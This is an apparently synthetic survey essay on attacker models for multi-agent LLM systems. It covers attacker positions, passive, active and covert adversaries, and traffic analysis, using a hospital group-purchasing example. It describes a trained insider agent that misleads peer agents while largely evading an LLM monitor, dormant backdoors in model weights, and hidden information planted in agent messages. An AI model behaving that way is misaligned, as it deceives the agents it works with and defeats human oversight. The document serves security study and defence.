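# Attacker models in multi-agent systems: observers, participants and training contributors, passive and active

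## What an attacker model states, and where an attacker can stand

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or by changing a shared environment. Today such an agent is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to produce text, combined with written instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser. Other fields study similar systems, such as computers that keep copies of one database in agreement, or companies that train one model together without pooling their data. Cryptographers and engineers in those fields developed ways to describe an attacker long before LLM agents existed.

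The number of agents in a system is not always obvious. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of multi-agent LLM systems. It counts principals, which are participants that others can address separately and whose outputs can change what the others do. Two principals may run on the same model, and a planner, a critic and a verifier that all work inside one principal count as one. This rule determines which members an attacker could take over while leaving the rest honest.

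Suppose seven hospitals want to buy infusion pumps together. Each runs an LLM agent whose instructions contain the hospital's budget, including the most it could pay per pump, which it would rather not reveal to the other six or to the pump makers. The agents discuss the purchase over several rounds and set a price ceiling for the group. An outside company runs a coordinator service that relays their messages, and a network provider carries the traffic. All seven agents use the same model, which the hospitals jointly fine-tune (train further). Each hospital computes a change to the model from its own purchasing records, and an aggregation server combines the seven changes into the next version.

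### Secure against whom

Whether the budgets are secure in this arrangement depends on who the attacker is. A pump maker who sees only the final ceiling may learn little. The network provider learns a great deal if the hospitals send their messages unencrypted, and much less if they encrypt the connection to the coordinator. That encryption doesn't protect the budgets from the coordinator company, because the messages are decrypted on the company's own machines.

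El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured this dependence in *AgentLeak*. They ran systems in which one agent coordinates and others do the work through 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate life, using five models of the GPT-4o generation. They searched 4,979 recorded runs for private data that the task did not require. Final answers leaked such data in 27.2% of the multi-agent runs, and messages between agents leaked it in 68.8%. A single agent leaked it in its final answer in 43.2% of runs. Dividing the work among several agents therefore improved privacy against an attacker who reads only final answers, but it added messages between agents, which leaked private data much more often to anyone who could read them.

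The higher figure, 68.8%, counts data that passes between two agents of one system, even if no attacker reads it. A hospital group might not mind some of this sharing. El Yagoubi and colleagues justify counting internal channels partly by arguing that infrastructure providers, or attackers who have broken in elsewhere, could access them. Yet their threat model excludes attackers with administrative access to the infrastructure. Anyone worried about the coordinator company would have to add that attacker back before drawing a conclusion from the figure.

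An attacker model is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker. A threat model includes an attacker model, along with the system's boundary, what needs protection, and the parts the defender trusts. The literature often doesn't distinguish the two terms. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that a threat model covers who might attack and why, what the attacker can do, and which guarantees the system should give under which circumstances. They add that claims about whether safeguards are adequate depend on it. A security claim without a threat model is incomplete, because nobody can tell what would refute it.

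### The four parts

An attacker model has four parts. Position is where in the system the attacker acts from. Behaviour is whether the attacker follows the system's rules and only draws inferences (passive) or breaks them (active). Power is how much the attacker controls, knows and can compute. Goal is what the attacker is trying to achieve.

Two attackers can be alike in some parts of the model and differ in others. Suppose one of the seven hospitals sends truthful messages, but keeps a copy of everything it receives and tries to work out a neighbour's budget. Now suppose the same hospital lies about its needs to push the ceiling up. Its position and power are the same in both cases, but its behaviour and goal are different, and so is the defence. Hiding the budgets from the other hospitals would frustrate the first attacker, but might well help the second by making its lies harder to check.

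Security engineers usually sort an attacker's goals by which of three properties the attacker tries to destroy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues explain that confidentiality means only authorised people can get at a piece of information, integrity means nobody can alter or corrupt data without detection, and availability means the system works for its legitimate users when they need it. In the hospital example, a leaked budget breaches confidentiality, and a ceiling that one hospital has shifted by lying breaches integrity. Availability fails if a participant stalls the discussion until the tender closes and the group has no ceiling.

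The relative importance of these three varies by system. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, judges integrity to be the dominant target at every layer of an agent system and availability a rare one, since few attackers set out mainly to take agents offline. Availability deserves more attention in a joint purchase with a deadline than it does for agents in general. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, add a concern about accountability, namely whether a reviewer can trust the logs after an incident. This can also be treated as a matter of integrity, with the logs as the thing to protect.

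Other works divide the attacker model differently. The benchmark *TAMAS* (2025) describes its attacker by goal, background knowledge and capabilities. It treats the attacker's position as part of the capabilities, which include planting content in prompts or in the environment, compromising one or more agents through their instructions, and adding malicious tools. A verdict on that attacker therefore covers several attackers in different positions. Chu uses position, knowledge, goal and persistence, where persistence separates a single interaction from a campaign over many sessions. The essential items for Yang and colleagues are position, capabilities, persistence, and the party and property under protection. Knowledge and persistence both fit under power, so translating these schemes into the one used here loses little.

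None of the three has a separate entry for behaviour, meaning whether the attacker is passive or active. In research on LLM agents the attacker nearly always plants content, lies or manipulates, so the question rarely comes up. It does come up in older work on distributed learning, where many parties train a model together. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats passive or active as a separate factor, alongside the attacker's access to the model and whether the attack happens during training or use. Without that entry, the model has no place for the truthful but inquisitive hospital, and a designer can easily forget it.

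### Five positions

An observer is outside the system, reads messages or outputs, and sends nothing. The network provider is an observer if it only copies the hospitals' traffic, and so is a pump maker who reads the group's published tender. Only this position is passive by definition, because an attacker who sends and changes nothing can only infer information from what it reads.

Every other outsider can put something into the system. Some are users, such as a purchasing clerk who types requests to one hospital's agent and can try to persuade it to reveal more than it should. Others supply content, such as a pump maker whose online catalogue the agents consult. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish the two because a content supplier need not be a user, and a user may fetch planted content unknowingly. Checking user accounts would therefore catch the clerk but not the pump maker. The network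 provider also belongs to this group if it alters a message.

A participant controls one or more legitimate members of the running system. Any of the seven hospitals could be a participant, and so could a thief who has taken over a hospital's agent. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) define this position precisely for agents that reach a joint decision. Their insider sees only its own instructions and what its neighbours send it. Like an honest member, it can only send messages and declare decisions. It cannot alter the other agents' prompts or the channels between them, so it can influence them only by persuasion. The paper contrasts this insider with an external attacker, who tampers with prompts, infrastructure or communication channels.

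A training contributor supplies data, model updates or components used to train the agents. All seven hospitals are training contributors because they take part in the fine-tuning, and so is the company that built the original model. A contributor may attack for ordinary commercial reasons. Ma and colleagues describe a car insurer that invites other firms to contribute customer attributes to its risk model, and point out that a competitor could pose as a collaborator to spoil the training or steal the model.

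Unlike attackers in the other positions, this one acts before the discussion begins and need not be present for it. Chu argues that a harmful behaviour embedded in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) leaves no entry in the agents' memory for an auditor to find, and may lie dormant until a trigger sets it off, which could happen thousands of sessions later or never. A monitor that reads the hospitals' messages could detect the effect only after the trigger fires.

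An operator runs shared parts of the system, such as the coordinator, the message relay, a shared memory, or the server that aggregates training updates. In the hospital example, the operators are the coordinator company and whoever runs the aggregation server. Operators tend to see more than any single participant, and they can often decide who receives which information. The network provider also runs equipment that everyone depends on, so it could count as an operator. In this example it is an outsider, because the hospitals could switch to another carrier without changing anything in their own system. A threat model for a different system could reasonably draw that boundary elsewhere.

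One party may hold several positions at once. Each hospital is both a participant and a training contributor, so it can damage the shared model one month and exploit the damage in a later negotiation. If the coordinator company also runs the aggregation server, it sees both the hospitals' messages and their model updates. Analyzing each position separately will miss attacks that combine them.

### How published lists divide the ground

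Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system. A user-level adversary acts through an authorised user interface. A member adversary controls one or more participating principals. An infrastructure adversary controls shared components such as the coordinator, the router or the store of shared state. The table lists these positions alongside three other lists.

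| Position | Yang and colleagues | Chu, by type of actor | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | no separate place | no separate place | no separate place | external attacker who eavesdrops |
| Other outsider | external; user | user; environment | external attacker; malicious content provider; compromised service | external attacker who modifies or deletes messages |
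| Participant | member | peer agent | no separate place | malicious or curious participant |
| Training contributor | no separate place | developer; supply-chain actor | supply-chain attacker | malicious or curious participant, at the training stage |
| Operator | infrastructure | operator, in part | insider or developer, in part | no separate place |

Each list has gaps that follow from what its makers set out to study. Yang and colleagues study the complete run of a multi-agent system and trace each attack from where it enters to the failure it causes. Training happens before the run, so their scheme has no place for an attacker who tampers with it. One could classify a poisoned model under external services or under the member who poisoned it, but neither category fits a hospital that corrupts its model update in March and then negotiates properly in May. An investigator using the member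 category would look at the May transcripts, which are clean.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat one agent with tools as the typical case, which would explain why their five attacker classes don't include a fellow agent that has turned hostile. They do include a supply-chain attacker who can poison a stored copy of the model. They also place the model's weights in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. These choices are compatible, but any guarantee that relies on the trusted base no longer holds if that attacker succeeds.

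Ma and colleagues do not include a server among their threat models, although they later report work in which an honest-but-curious server recovered part of the participants' training data. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists malicious users, hostile content, compromised tools, malicious agents and insiders with elevated authority, but has no class for training contributors. It gives all these adversaries the same abilities: reading content, injecting it, manipulating tool outputs, and trying to replay or forge credentials. This is simple, but it does not show which abilities each class needs, so a designer cannot tell which classes removing an ability would stop.

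These works also use the same terms differently, which causes more confusion than the gaps do. Ju and colleagues use "insider" for an ordinary member of the group, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for a person with direct access to configuration, secrets and prompts, who is much closer to an operator. Two papers that both report safety against insiders may therefore have tested quite different attackers. Ju and colleagues also let an external attacker tamper with infrastructure, which Yang and colleagues treat as the ability of an attacker in a separate position. In Chu, the operator decides which tools an agent may use and what it logs. Each hospital in the hospital example does that for its own agent, so on Chu's usage there would be seven operators, and the coordinator company would not be one of them.

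All these lists sort attackers by role. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose further axes, two of which describe an attacker's place more precisely. The first is the attacker's position in the agent graph, the diagram of which agents can reach which others, directly or through intermediaries. The second is the influence radius, or how widely an attacker's actions spread through the agents' interactions. In the hospital example, the coordinator relays everything, so a hospital's message reaches all six others if the coordinator forwards it to everyone. If the coordinator first asks one agent to summarise each round, that agent's hospital gains a far longer reach without changing its role. A supplier whose catalogue only one agent reads begins with a radius of one, which grows when that agent repeats the catalogue's claims to the rest.

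A third axis is the source of intent. Harm may come from a human's instruction, from a tendency the agent acquired in training, or from a mixture, where a person sets the aim and the agent chooses the means. The damage can look identical from outside, but according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues the distinction matters because the remedies differ, such as access controls for a malicious user, and a change of reward or closer monitoring for an agent that learned the behaviour. In an attacker model the hospital's agent counts as a corrupted participant either way, because the other six agents receive the same messages.

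### What position leaves open

An attacker's position determines which messages reach it and where it can act, but little else. Yang and colleagues say that position alone does not determine capability, because attackers in the same position may differ in whether they can alter messages, routing, shared state, membership, the way the system combines answers, or the authority that one agent hands to another. For example, one coordinator company might relay messages that the hospitals have signed, so any change would be detectable, while another relays unsigned text and also decides which agents may join. Both are operators, but only the second could fake a hospital's message or admit an eighth agent that belongs to no hospital.

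Experiments by Ju and colleagues show how much attackers in the same position can differ. One insider joined three honest agents, each running Qwen3.5-9B, in a three-round debate over multiple-choice exam questions. The honest agents' majority vote decided the group's answer. The insider knew the honest agents' instructions and had logged transcripts of earlier discussions, but it had no access to their weights and only a limited number of live interactions with them. An insider trained on those transcripts reduced the group's accuracy from 69% to 25%, while the strongest earlier persuasion attack, made from the same position, left it at 43%. An LLM monitor flagged the earlier attacker in 59% of debates and the new one in 13%.

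The word "participant" covers both attackers, but they differ in preparation and hence in power. One had a model of how its listeners respond and had practised on it. The honest agents ran on a small model, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about larger ones, though Ju and colleagues report that the attack carried over to other models and to larger groups. An attacker model that states only "one of the seven hospitals is malicious" omits the attacker's preparation, which changed the result by eighteen percentage points in this experiment. A hospital in a group that buys together every year almost certainly has records of past negotiations, which it could use to prepare.

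An attacker's position can also change while the system runs. A supplier who plants text that takes over one hospital's agent starts as an outsider and then acts through a participant. El Yagoubi and colleagues put both stages on one scale of strength, so their strongest adversary may be a malicious insider with valid credentials or an external attacker who has already broken in. The single scale is convenient for testing, but it leaves out how hard it was to break in. When several agents are compromised, security analysts usually assume the worst case, in which a single adversary controls them all. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the same assumption may suit multi-agent systems, and warn that such a coalition can expand by winning over more agents.

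Membership may change during a run too. Of 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 fix the membership before the run starts, and the other two allow limited creation of new agents under one administrator. Deployed systems may create agents, reroute messages and hand over authority as they work. A statement such as "at most two of the seven are corrupt" then needs a rule for who counts as one of the seven. If any hospital may start extra agents for subtasks and each extra agent gets a say on the ceiling, one dishonest hospital can outnumber the other six.

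## Choosing between a passive and an active attacker

Once the threat model defines who counts as one of the seven hospitals, its author must decide whether the dishonest ones are passive or active. Cryptographers developed exact definitions of both for parties that compute a joint result from inputs each wants to keep private. The rules in that setting form a protocol, which gives each party a program that determines what it sends at every step.

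### What a passive participant may learn

A passive participant runs its program exactly as written and then studies what it saw. Cryptographers also call it semi-honest or honest-but-curious. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs, defines the party's view as its own input, its random choices and the messages it received. With two parties whose inputs are x and y, the first party's view is

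view₁(x, y) = (x, r; m₁, …, mₜ)

where r stands for the random choices and the m's for the messages.

Requiring that this view reveal nothing about y would be too strict. Suppose hospitals A and B compute the lower of their two price limits. If A's limit is €900 and the result is €850, A learns that B's limit is €850. No protocol could prevent this, because A can work it out from its own input and the result. A useful definition has to isolate what A learns beyond what those two values reveal.

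Cryptographers do so with a simulator, a program that receives only A's input and output and tries to forge a view that looks real. Write g₁(x, y) for the output the first party should get. The protocol is secure against a passive first party if there is an efficient simulator S₁ such that, for all inputs x and y,

S₁(x, g₁(x, y)) ≈ view₁(x, y)

The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length. Someone who knows only the first party's input and output could therefore have written everything that party saw, so the messages gave it no extra information.

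Now suppose B writes to A, "we could go up to €1,100", and the result is A's own limit of €900. The simulator receives 900 as input and 900 as output, and would receive the same two numbers if B's limit were €950. It therefore cannot determine which figure to put in the forged message, so the protocol fails.

This formula, together with a requirement that the parties get the right result, is enough when the inputs determine the result. If the result involves chance, the simulated view must match the real one jointly with both parties' outputs. Lindell's example is a function that gives each of two parties an independent random sample of their pooled data. A protocol that gave both parties the same sample would pass the simpler test because each view looks right on its own, but each party would know the other's sample.

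### What an active participant may do

A protocol can be secure against a passive attacker but fail when one party deviates slightly. Lindell shows this with oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two secret bits and a receiver obtains the one it chooses without the sender learning which. The sender publishes a function that anyone can compute but only the sender can reverse. The receiver sends back two values. It computes one by applying the function to a number it knows, and picks the other directly, so that it doesn't know which number produces it. The sender reverses both values and uses the results to mask the two bits. The receiver can remove the mask only where it knows the original number, so it gets one bit.

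A dishonest receiver makes both values from numbers it knows, and so can read both bits. The sender cannot detect this, because the values look the same either way. Lindell warns that in some natural protocols a party can do comparable damage just by choosing its random numbers non-randomly. Other tasks become trivial if everyone follows the rules. For example, one passive party can toss a fair coin for a group by tossing it in private and announcing the result.

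Active participants, which cryptographers also call malicious, may do anything an efficient program can do. The passive test does not work for them, for two reasons. An active participant may use an input other than its own, so there is no fixed output to give the simulator. It may also corrupt the honest parties' results without any sign of this in its own view.

Cryptographers therefore compare two runs. In the ideal run, each party hands its input to a trusted party that nobody can corrupt. The attacker may hand over a false input or refuse. The trusted party computes the result and gives the attacker its output first, and the attacker then decides whether the honest party gets its output or only a notice that the run has stopped. In the real run there is no trusted party, and the participants have only the protocol. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient attacker A on the real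 run, there is an efficient attacker S on the ideal run such that

IDEAL(S; x, y) ≈ REAL(A; x, y)

Each side stands for the joint output of the honest party and the attacker. In words, anything an attacker can achieve against the protocol, it could also achieve if a trusted party did all the work. Privacy, correctness and independence of inputs all follow. Independence of inputs means, for example, that a cheating bidder in a sealed auction cannot ensure that its bid is always one dollar above a rival's.

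The definition also tolerates anything an attacker can do in the ideal run. An attacker may enter a false input, so a hospital that exaggerates its needs to push up the price ceiling does not violate the definition, and a proof of security against active attackers offers no protection from it. The attacker may also take its result and then stop the run. Lindell allows this in the two-party case because, in general, no protocol can prevent it without an honest majority. This is one of several limits that depend on how many participants are active.

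### Whether active security covers passive attackers

A protocol that withstands active attackers does not always withstand passive ones, as Hazay and Lindell (2010) point out in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*. A designer might reasonably assume otherwise, since an active attacker may choose to follow the rules, but a very small protocol is enough to show why this assumption can fail.

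Let a be 1 if a particular pump has ever failed at hospital A, and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for hospital B. B should learn a OR b, which is 1 if at least one hospital has had a failure, and A should learn nothing. In the protocol, A sends a to B, and B computes a OR b.

This protocol is secure against an active B. In the ideal run, B could enter 0 whatever its true record, and the trusted party would return a OR 0, which is a. The real message therefore gives B nothing it couldn't have obtained in the ideal run. The protocol is also secure against an active A, since sending the wrong bit amounts to entering a false input.

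The same protocol fails against a passive B that holds 1. B's correct output is 1 whatever a is, so B should learn nothing about a, yet it receives a. The simulator must forge that message, and it has only input 1 and output 1 to work from, whether a is 0 or 1. If it writes 1 with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p when a is 1 and p when a is 0. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so the forgery is easy to recognise.

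The University of Illinois' *Homework 2* (2025), from a course on secure computation, sets the same problem with AND in place of OR. There the party holding 0 learns the other party's input, which the output alone would not reveal. An active party could have learned that input anyway by entering 1.

Active security does not always imply passive security, because the simulator can do more in the active setting. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, note that letting the real attacker change its input also lets the ideal attacker change its input, which makes some protocols easier to simulate. Hazay and Lindell fix this by letting the passive participant change its input too, before the run begins. Active security then implies passive security.

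The amendment makes the theorem hold, but it may not protect the hospitals. Even if B's staff would never falsify a record, the protocol above still puts A's pump failure in B's log, where a curious employee or a later intruder can read it. A designer worried about this should test the protocol against the unamended passive attacker as well as the active one.

The standard definition of active security also assumes a single attacker and sets no limit on what honest participants learn about each other, as Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky observe in *MPC with Friends and Foes* (MPC is secure multiparty computation). Some protocols split each participant's input into shares so that any f + 1 shares reveal it, where f is the number of participants the attacker controls. Suppose two of the seven hospitals are dishonest and send their shares to an honest one. The honest hospital can combine these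 with its own shares to reconstruct every hospital's input, although the dishonest pair cannot.

Alon and colleagues add protection against up to h honest-but-curious members, who might pool what they know, alongside up to f active attackers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that n parties can compute every function with this protection, and with delivery of the result guaranteed, exactly when 2f + h < n. Seven hospitals can therefore tolerate two curious members alongside two active attackers, but none alongside three. Counting the curious members as extra active attackers doesn't always give this protection, because some protocols that withstand f + 1 active attackers still let f of them leak secrets to an honest member.

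### The same words in machine learning

The terms "passive" and "active" change meaning when the seven hospitals fine-tune their shared model. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, needed both the cryptographic and the machine-learning meanings because they protect joint training with encryption. They found that earlier machine-learning papers used the terms inconsistently, and they introduced prefixes to distinguish the two sets of meanings.

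An ML-passive attacker observes legitimate model updates and draws inferences from them without altering the training. An ML-active attacker influences the model during training so that it reveals more about other members' data, for instance by training on specially crafted inputs. A crypto-passive attacker follows the protocol, while a crypto-active attacker may depart from it in any way. A hospital that invents purchasing records and computes its update from them exactly as prescribed is therefore ML-active but crypto-passive. The table applies these definitions to four cases.

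| What one hospital does | Machine learning | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on its real records and analyses the shared model | passive | passive |
| Trains as prescribed, but on invented records | active | passive |
| Reverses the training step on chosen records, raising the model's error on them | active | active if the protocol prescribes the training step, passive if the protocol starts from a finished update |
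| Trains honestly, but breaks the rules of the encrypted exchange that combines the updates | outside the definition | active |

The third case depends on where the protocol begins. If the protocol only adds up seven finished updates, each update is an input, and no rule covers how a hospital produced it. If the protocol also covers the training step, the same act is a deviation. Two engineers could describe the same system in these two ways, and one would call the hospital passive while the other would call it active.

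Mazzone and colleagues assume semi-honest participants in the cryptographic sense. In one of their tests, encrypting a single layer of the model reduced by a factor of 17.8 an attacker's ability to tell whether a record had been in the training data, compared with training without encryption. Semi-honest participants can still craft their training data, though a reader from machine learning might assume otherwise. Mazzone and colleagues address such attacks separately, arguing that the active variants are not feasible against their scheme. If a threat model uses "semi-honest" without defining it, readers can't tell whether crafted data was considered.

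### Attackers who fear being caught

Aumann and Lindell's covert attacker models the many organisations that would cheat if they could get away with it but are deterred by the embarrassment of exposure. It may deviate from the protocol in any way, and the protocol guarantees a specified probability of catching it.

Their first idea was to call an attacker covert if its messages look like an honest party's. They rejected it, partly because a difference in behaviour may not show in a single run. If the protocol tells a party to send a random bit and it always sends 1, nobody can accuse it after one run, since an honest party sends 1 half the time. The protocol therefore has to tell the honest parties when to declare that a particular member has cheated. The chance of detection also can't be fixed, because a party that cheats in one run out of a hundred can't be caught in half of all runs.

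Aumann and Lindell tie detection to the amount of cheating. If an attacker's strategy lets it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × p. The number ε, the deterrence factor, is at most 1. Successful cheating here means achieving something that would be impossible in the ideal run, so a party that uses pseudorandom numbers where the protocol prescribes random ones has not cheated. In their simplest version, the formal condition is

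Pr(all honest parties name the same cheater) ≥ ε × Δ

up to a negligible amount, where Δ is the margin by which an efficient program can tell the real run from the ideal one.

This version lets an attacker arrange to be caught only when the victim's secret has a particular value. For example, the attacker can spoil one of the two items in an oblivious transfer, so that only a receiver who chose that item notices. The "explicit-cheat" version prevents this by making the attacker decide to cheat before it learns anything. In the ideal run, the attacker sends the trusted party a request to cheat and receives everyone's inputs, and the trusted party exposes it with probability ε. Under the "strong explicit-cheat" version, the attacker gets the inputs only if it is not exposed.

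Suppose a hospital values the other budgets at G and would lose L if exposed. Under the explicit-cheat version, it keeps what it learned even when caught, so with ε = ½, L must be more than 2G to deter it. Under the strong version, L only has to be more than G. When ε is practically 1, the strong version is equivalent to full active security.

The covert model suits hospitals that buy together every year and have reputations to protect, but not a thief who has taken over one hospital's agent, because the thief loses nothing if the others expel that hospital. The explicit-cheat version doesn't protect the budgets from such an attacker at any value of ε, because the attacker receives them even when caught. The strong version protects them only when the cheating is caught, so ε would have to be close to 1.

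### Cost, accountability and detection

The usual argument for assuming a passive attacker is that defending against one takes less work. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, the designer then needs protection against only one known program, the protocol itself, whereas an active attacker may run any efficient program. Lindell argues that passive security suits a group whose members essentially trust each other but want no record of their inputs to turn up elsewhere. A passively secure protocol can also be a first stage, since some compilers convert such protocols into actively secure ones. Lindell and Pinkas, in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*, judged the best-known compiler not very practical because it relies on general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything more.

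Aumann and Lindell put numbers on the middle option. In the classic protocol for two parties, due to Andrew Yao, one party sends a scrambled version of the whole computation and the other evaluates it. This is secure only against passive parties, since the sender could scramble a different computation. For covert security, the sender prepares ℓ scrambled copies, and the receiver opens all but one to check them. The parties also split each input bit into m random pieces, which closes another route for cheating. The deterrence factor is then

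ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three pieces give ε = ½, and ten of each give about 0.9. Covert security with ε = ½ was a constant factor less efficient than Yao's protocol. The bandwidth of a leading protocol for active attackers grew in proportion to a security parameter that had to be at least 680, though its designers conjectured that 160 would be enough. These figures reflect the state of the art in 2010 and shouldn't be used to estimate overhead today, but they show that efficiency depended on the attacker.

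Accountability favours the covert model, on two conditions that Aumann and Lindell insist on. The honest parties must agree on who cheated, since otherwise they can't punish anyone, and they must never accuse an honest member. Crashes make false accusations harder to avoid, because the basic definition may treat a party that halts midway as a cheat. Aumann and Lindell reply that a party can save its state to disk and resume, and they also offer a stricter version in which halting never counts as cheating. If the hospitals would expel a member because of an accusation, they should probably insist on the stricter version.

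The choice also depends on how likely a deviation is to be detected. In the oblivious transfer above, the sender would see nothing unusual however often the receiver cheated, so years without an incident would be no evidence that the receiver was passive.

### When the messages are free text

So far, the rules have settled which messages a party may send. The agents in the pump purchase, however, write to each other in ordinary language, and their rules may fix only whose turn it is and who receives what. They can then send any text, including a clever but false argument. The trained insider in the experiments of Ju and colleagues was passive in the form of its messages, because it stayed within such limits, but it was plainly active in its effect, because it led the group to many more wrong answers.

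Hidden content is also harder to rule out. Alon and colleagues note that when a protocol leaves a sender some room for choice, the sender can plant extra information in its messages that honest recipients cannot detect. Ordinary language leaves far more room for choice than the cryptographic protocols they had in mind.

Free text also makes it less clear what a passive attacker can do. A cryptographic protocol determines everything a passive party sends, so the party can't probe for information. In free text, a curious hospital's agent can ask its neighbour whether €1,000 would be a problem. The question breaks no rule, but the answer may reveal the neighbour's budget. Honest agents are unpredictable too, and *AgentLeak* recorded them passing on private data that the task didn't need. Since no fixed program determines what they write, there is little basis for a simulation proof, and a designer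 can mostly only measure what a passive attacker would learn from particular models with particular instructions.

A hospital could mislead the others while following the rules, even if the rules required each agent to send exactly what a named model produces from its instructions and a given random seed. Any other message would then be a deviation, and perhaps a provable one, but each hospital writes its own agent's instructions and could tell the agent to mislead. As with the invented training records, the dishonesty would be in the input.

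An attacker model for systems of this kind needs an explicit baseline. A workable one counts a hospital as passive if it runs its agent with the instructions the group agreed on and only reads the transcript afterwards, and as active if it changes the instructions, tools or messages to serve its own ends. Leading questions and misleading arguments then count as active if the hospital planned them. This is close to the definition that Aumann and Lindell rejected for covert attackers, and one of their objections still applies, because honest agents also ask about budgets and sometimes argue badly. A single transcript will therefore rarely prove whether a hospital was passive or active. The baseline is useful for stating what a defence assumes, but detecting cheating requires something that others can check, such as a quoted price they can compare with the catalogue.

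The hospitals could also decide the ceiling outside the conversation, with each submitting one number after the discussion and a secure protocol setting the ceiling at the median. The ideal run is then well defined for that step, and the cryptographic guarantees apply to it. They don't cover the discussion, so if a false argument persuades a hospital to submit a lower number, that number still counts as its chosen input in the proof.

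## When the attacker is outside: reading, altering or planting messages

The hospitals' agents set the price ceiling by discussing it over other companies' networks and drawing on documents that other people write. An outsider can therefore attack the discussion without controlling any hospital's agent. The weakest outside attacker is the observer, who can only read messages.

An observer who reads unencrypted messages can learn the budgets that agents accidentally reveal, and can also try to infer the topology, or agent graph. The attacker in *Illusion* (2026) attempts this from the ordered sequence of messages, with no prior knowledge of the agents or their roles. Knowing the topology helps in planning a later attack, because it shows which agent reaches the most others and is therefore most worth deceiving.

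If the hospitals encrypt their connections, the observer can no longer read the messages but can still see how large each one is, when it passes and which machines exchange it. Security researchers call the study of these traces traffic analysis.

### Topics and tasks in encrypted traffic

LLM services expose more through message sizes than most services do, because of how they deliver text. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the usual encryption for web connections, hides the token but preserves its length:

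size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. If one packet is four bytes larger than the last, its token is four letters longer. When a packet carries several tokens, the observer learns only their combined length, as *NetEcho* (2025) explains.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether such traces reveal the subject of a conversation. The researchers put 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions per model. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on wordings held back from training. They then projected the results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. In this projection, an observer would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms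 for 17 of the 28 models.

McDonald and Bar Or themselves say that this projection needs caution. A classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 10,000 could easily make no mistakes on 11,716 questions, but in the projected traffic it would raise five false alarms for every conversation it correctly found. The experiment shows that the topic leaks, but not that an observer could search a whole country's traffic with almost no errors.

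OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random-length padding to each piece of streamed text. On one model, padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect separation of target from background. McDonald and Bar Or still judge that the remaining leak probably poses no practical risk with current techniques. When the target topic is rare, a classifier can score this high and still flag mostly unrelated conversations. For another model, with a score of 90.1%, they projected that only about 1% of flagged conversations would be on the topic.

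A team of agents leaves a longer traffic trace than a single conversation, since each agent may call a model many times. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded thousands of runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, including bargaining, coding and contract analysis. Their observer saw the size, timing and direction of packets between the agents and the model, but no messages between agents. A classifier identified the kind of task with about 86% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The abstract gives a best figure of 90.7%, but the detailed results don't match it, so the lower number is safer to use.

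The observer's classifier reached 66.5% accuracy using only one agent's traffic when the agents wrote to each other directly, and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. It needed training examples from a similarly organised team, because accuracy fell to 52% when it was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other.

The conditions favoured the attacker. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, and the classifier was given the ten possible tasks and the start and end of each run. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that similar earlier attacks, which identified the websites people visited, often did worse on real traffic than in the laboratory. For the hospitals, an observer could plausibly learn that an agent is bargaining, but these experiments did not recover the figure it is bargaining over.

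### Who contacts whom

A network has to know where to deliver a message, so encrypting the content still leaves the addresses visible. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, studied this in A2A, a protocol through which agents from different vendors delegate tasks to each other. For each message m the observer records

obs(m) = (src, dst, t, ℓ, d)

which are the sender's and recipient's addresses, the time, the length and the direction. In agent systems the addresses can be informative in themselves, since agents often advertise their skills publicly. A lookup for a sanctions-screening agent, followed by calls to payment and contract-review agents, suggests that someone is preparing a cross-border deal.

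Dangol built nine classes of workflow from the protocol's official sample agents, each in three versions that combined different agents, and recorded 270 runs. A classifier that saw only the five items above identified the class in 67% of runs, against 11% by chance. Its accuracy was 37% after three-tenths of a workflow and reached the full 67% after four-tenths. When Dangol withheld a version from training, however, accuracy on that version fell to 18%, so the observer could recognise workflows it had seen before but learn little about a new one.

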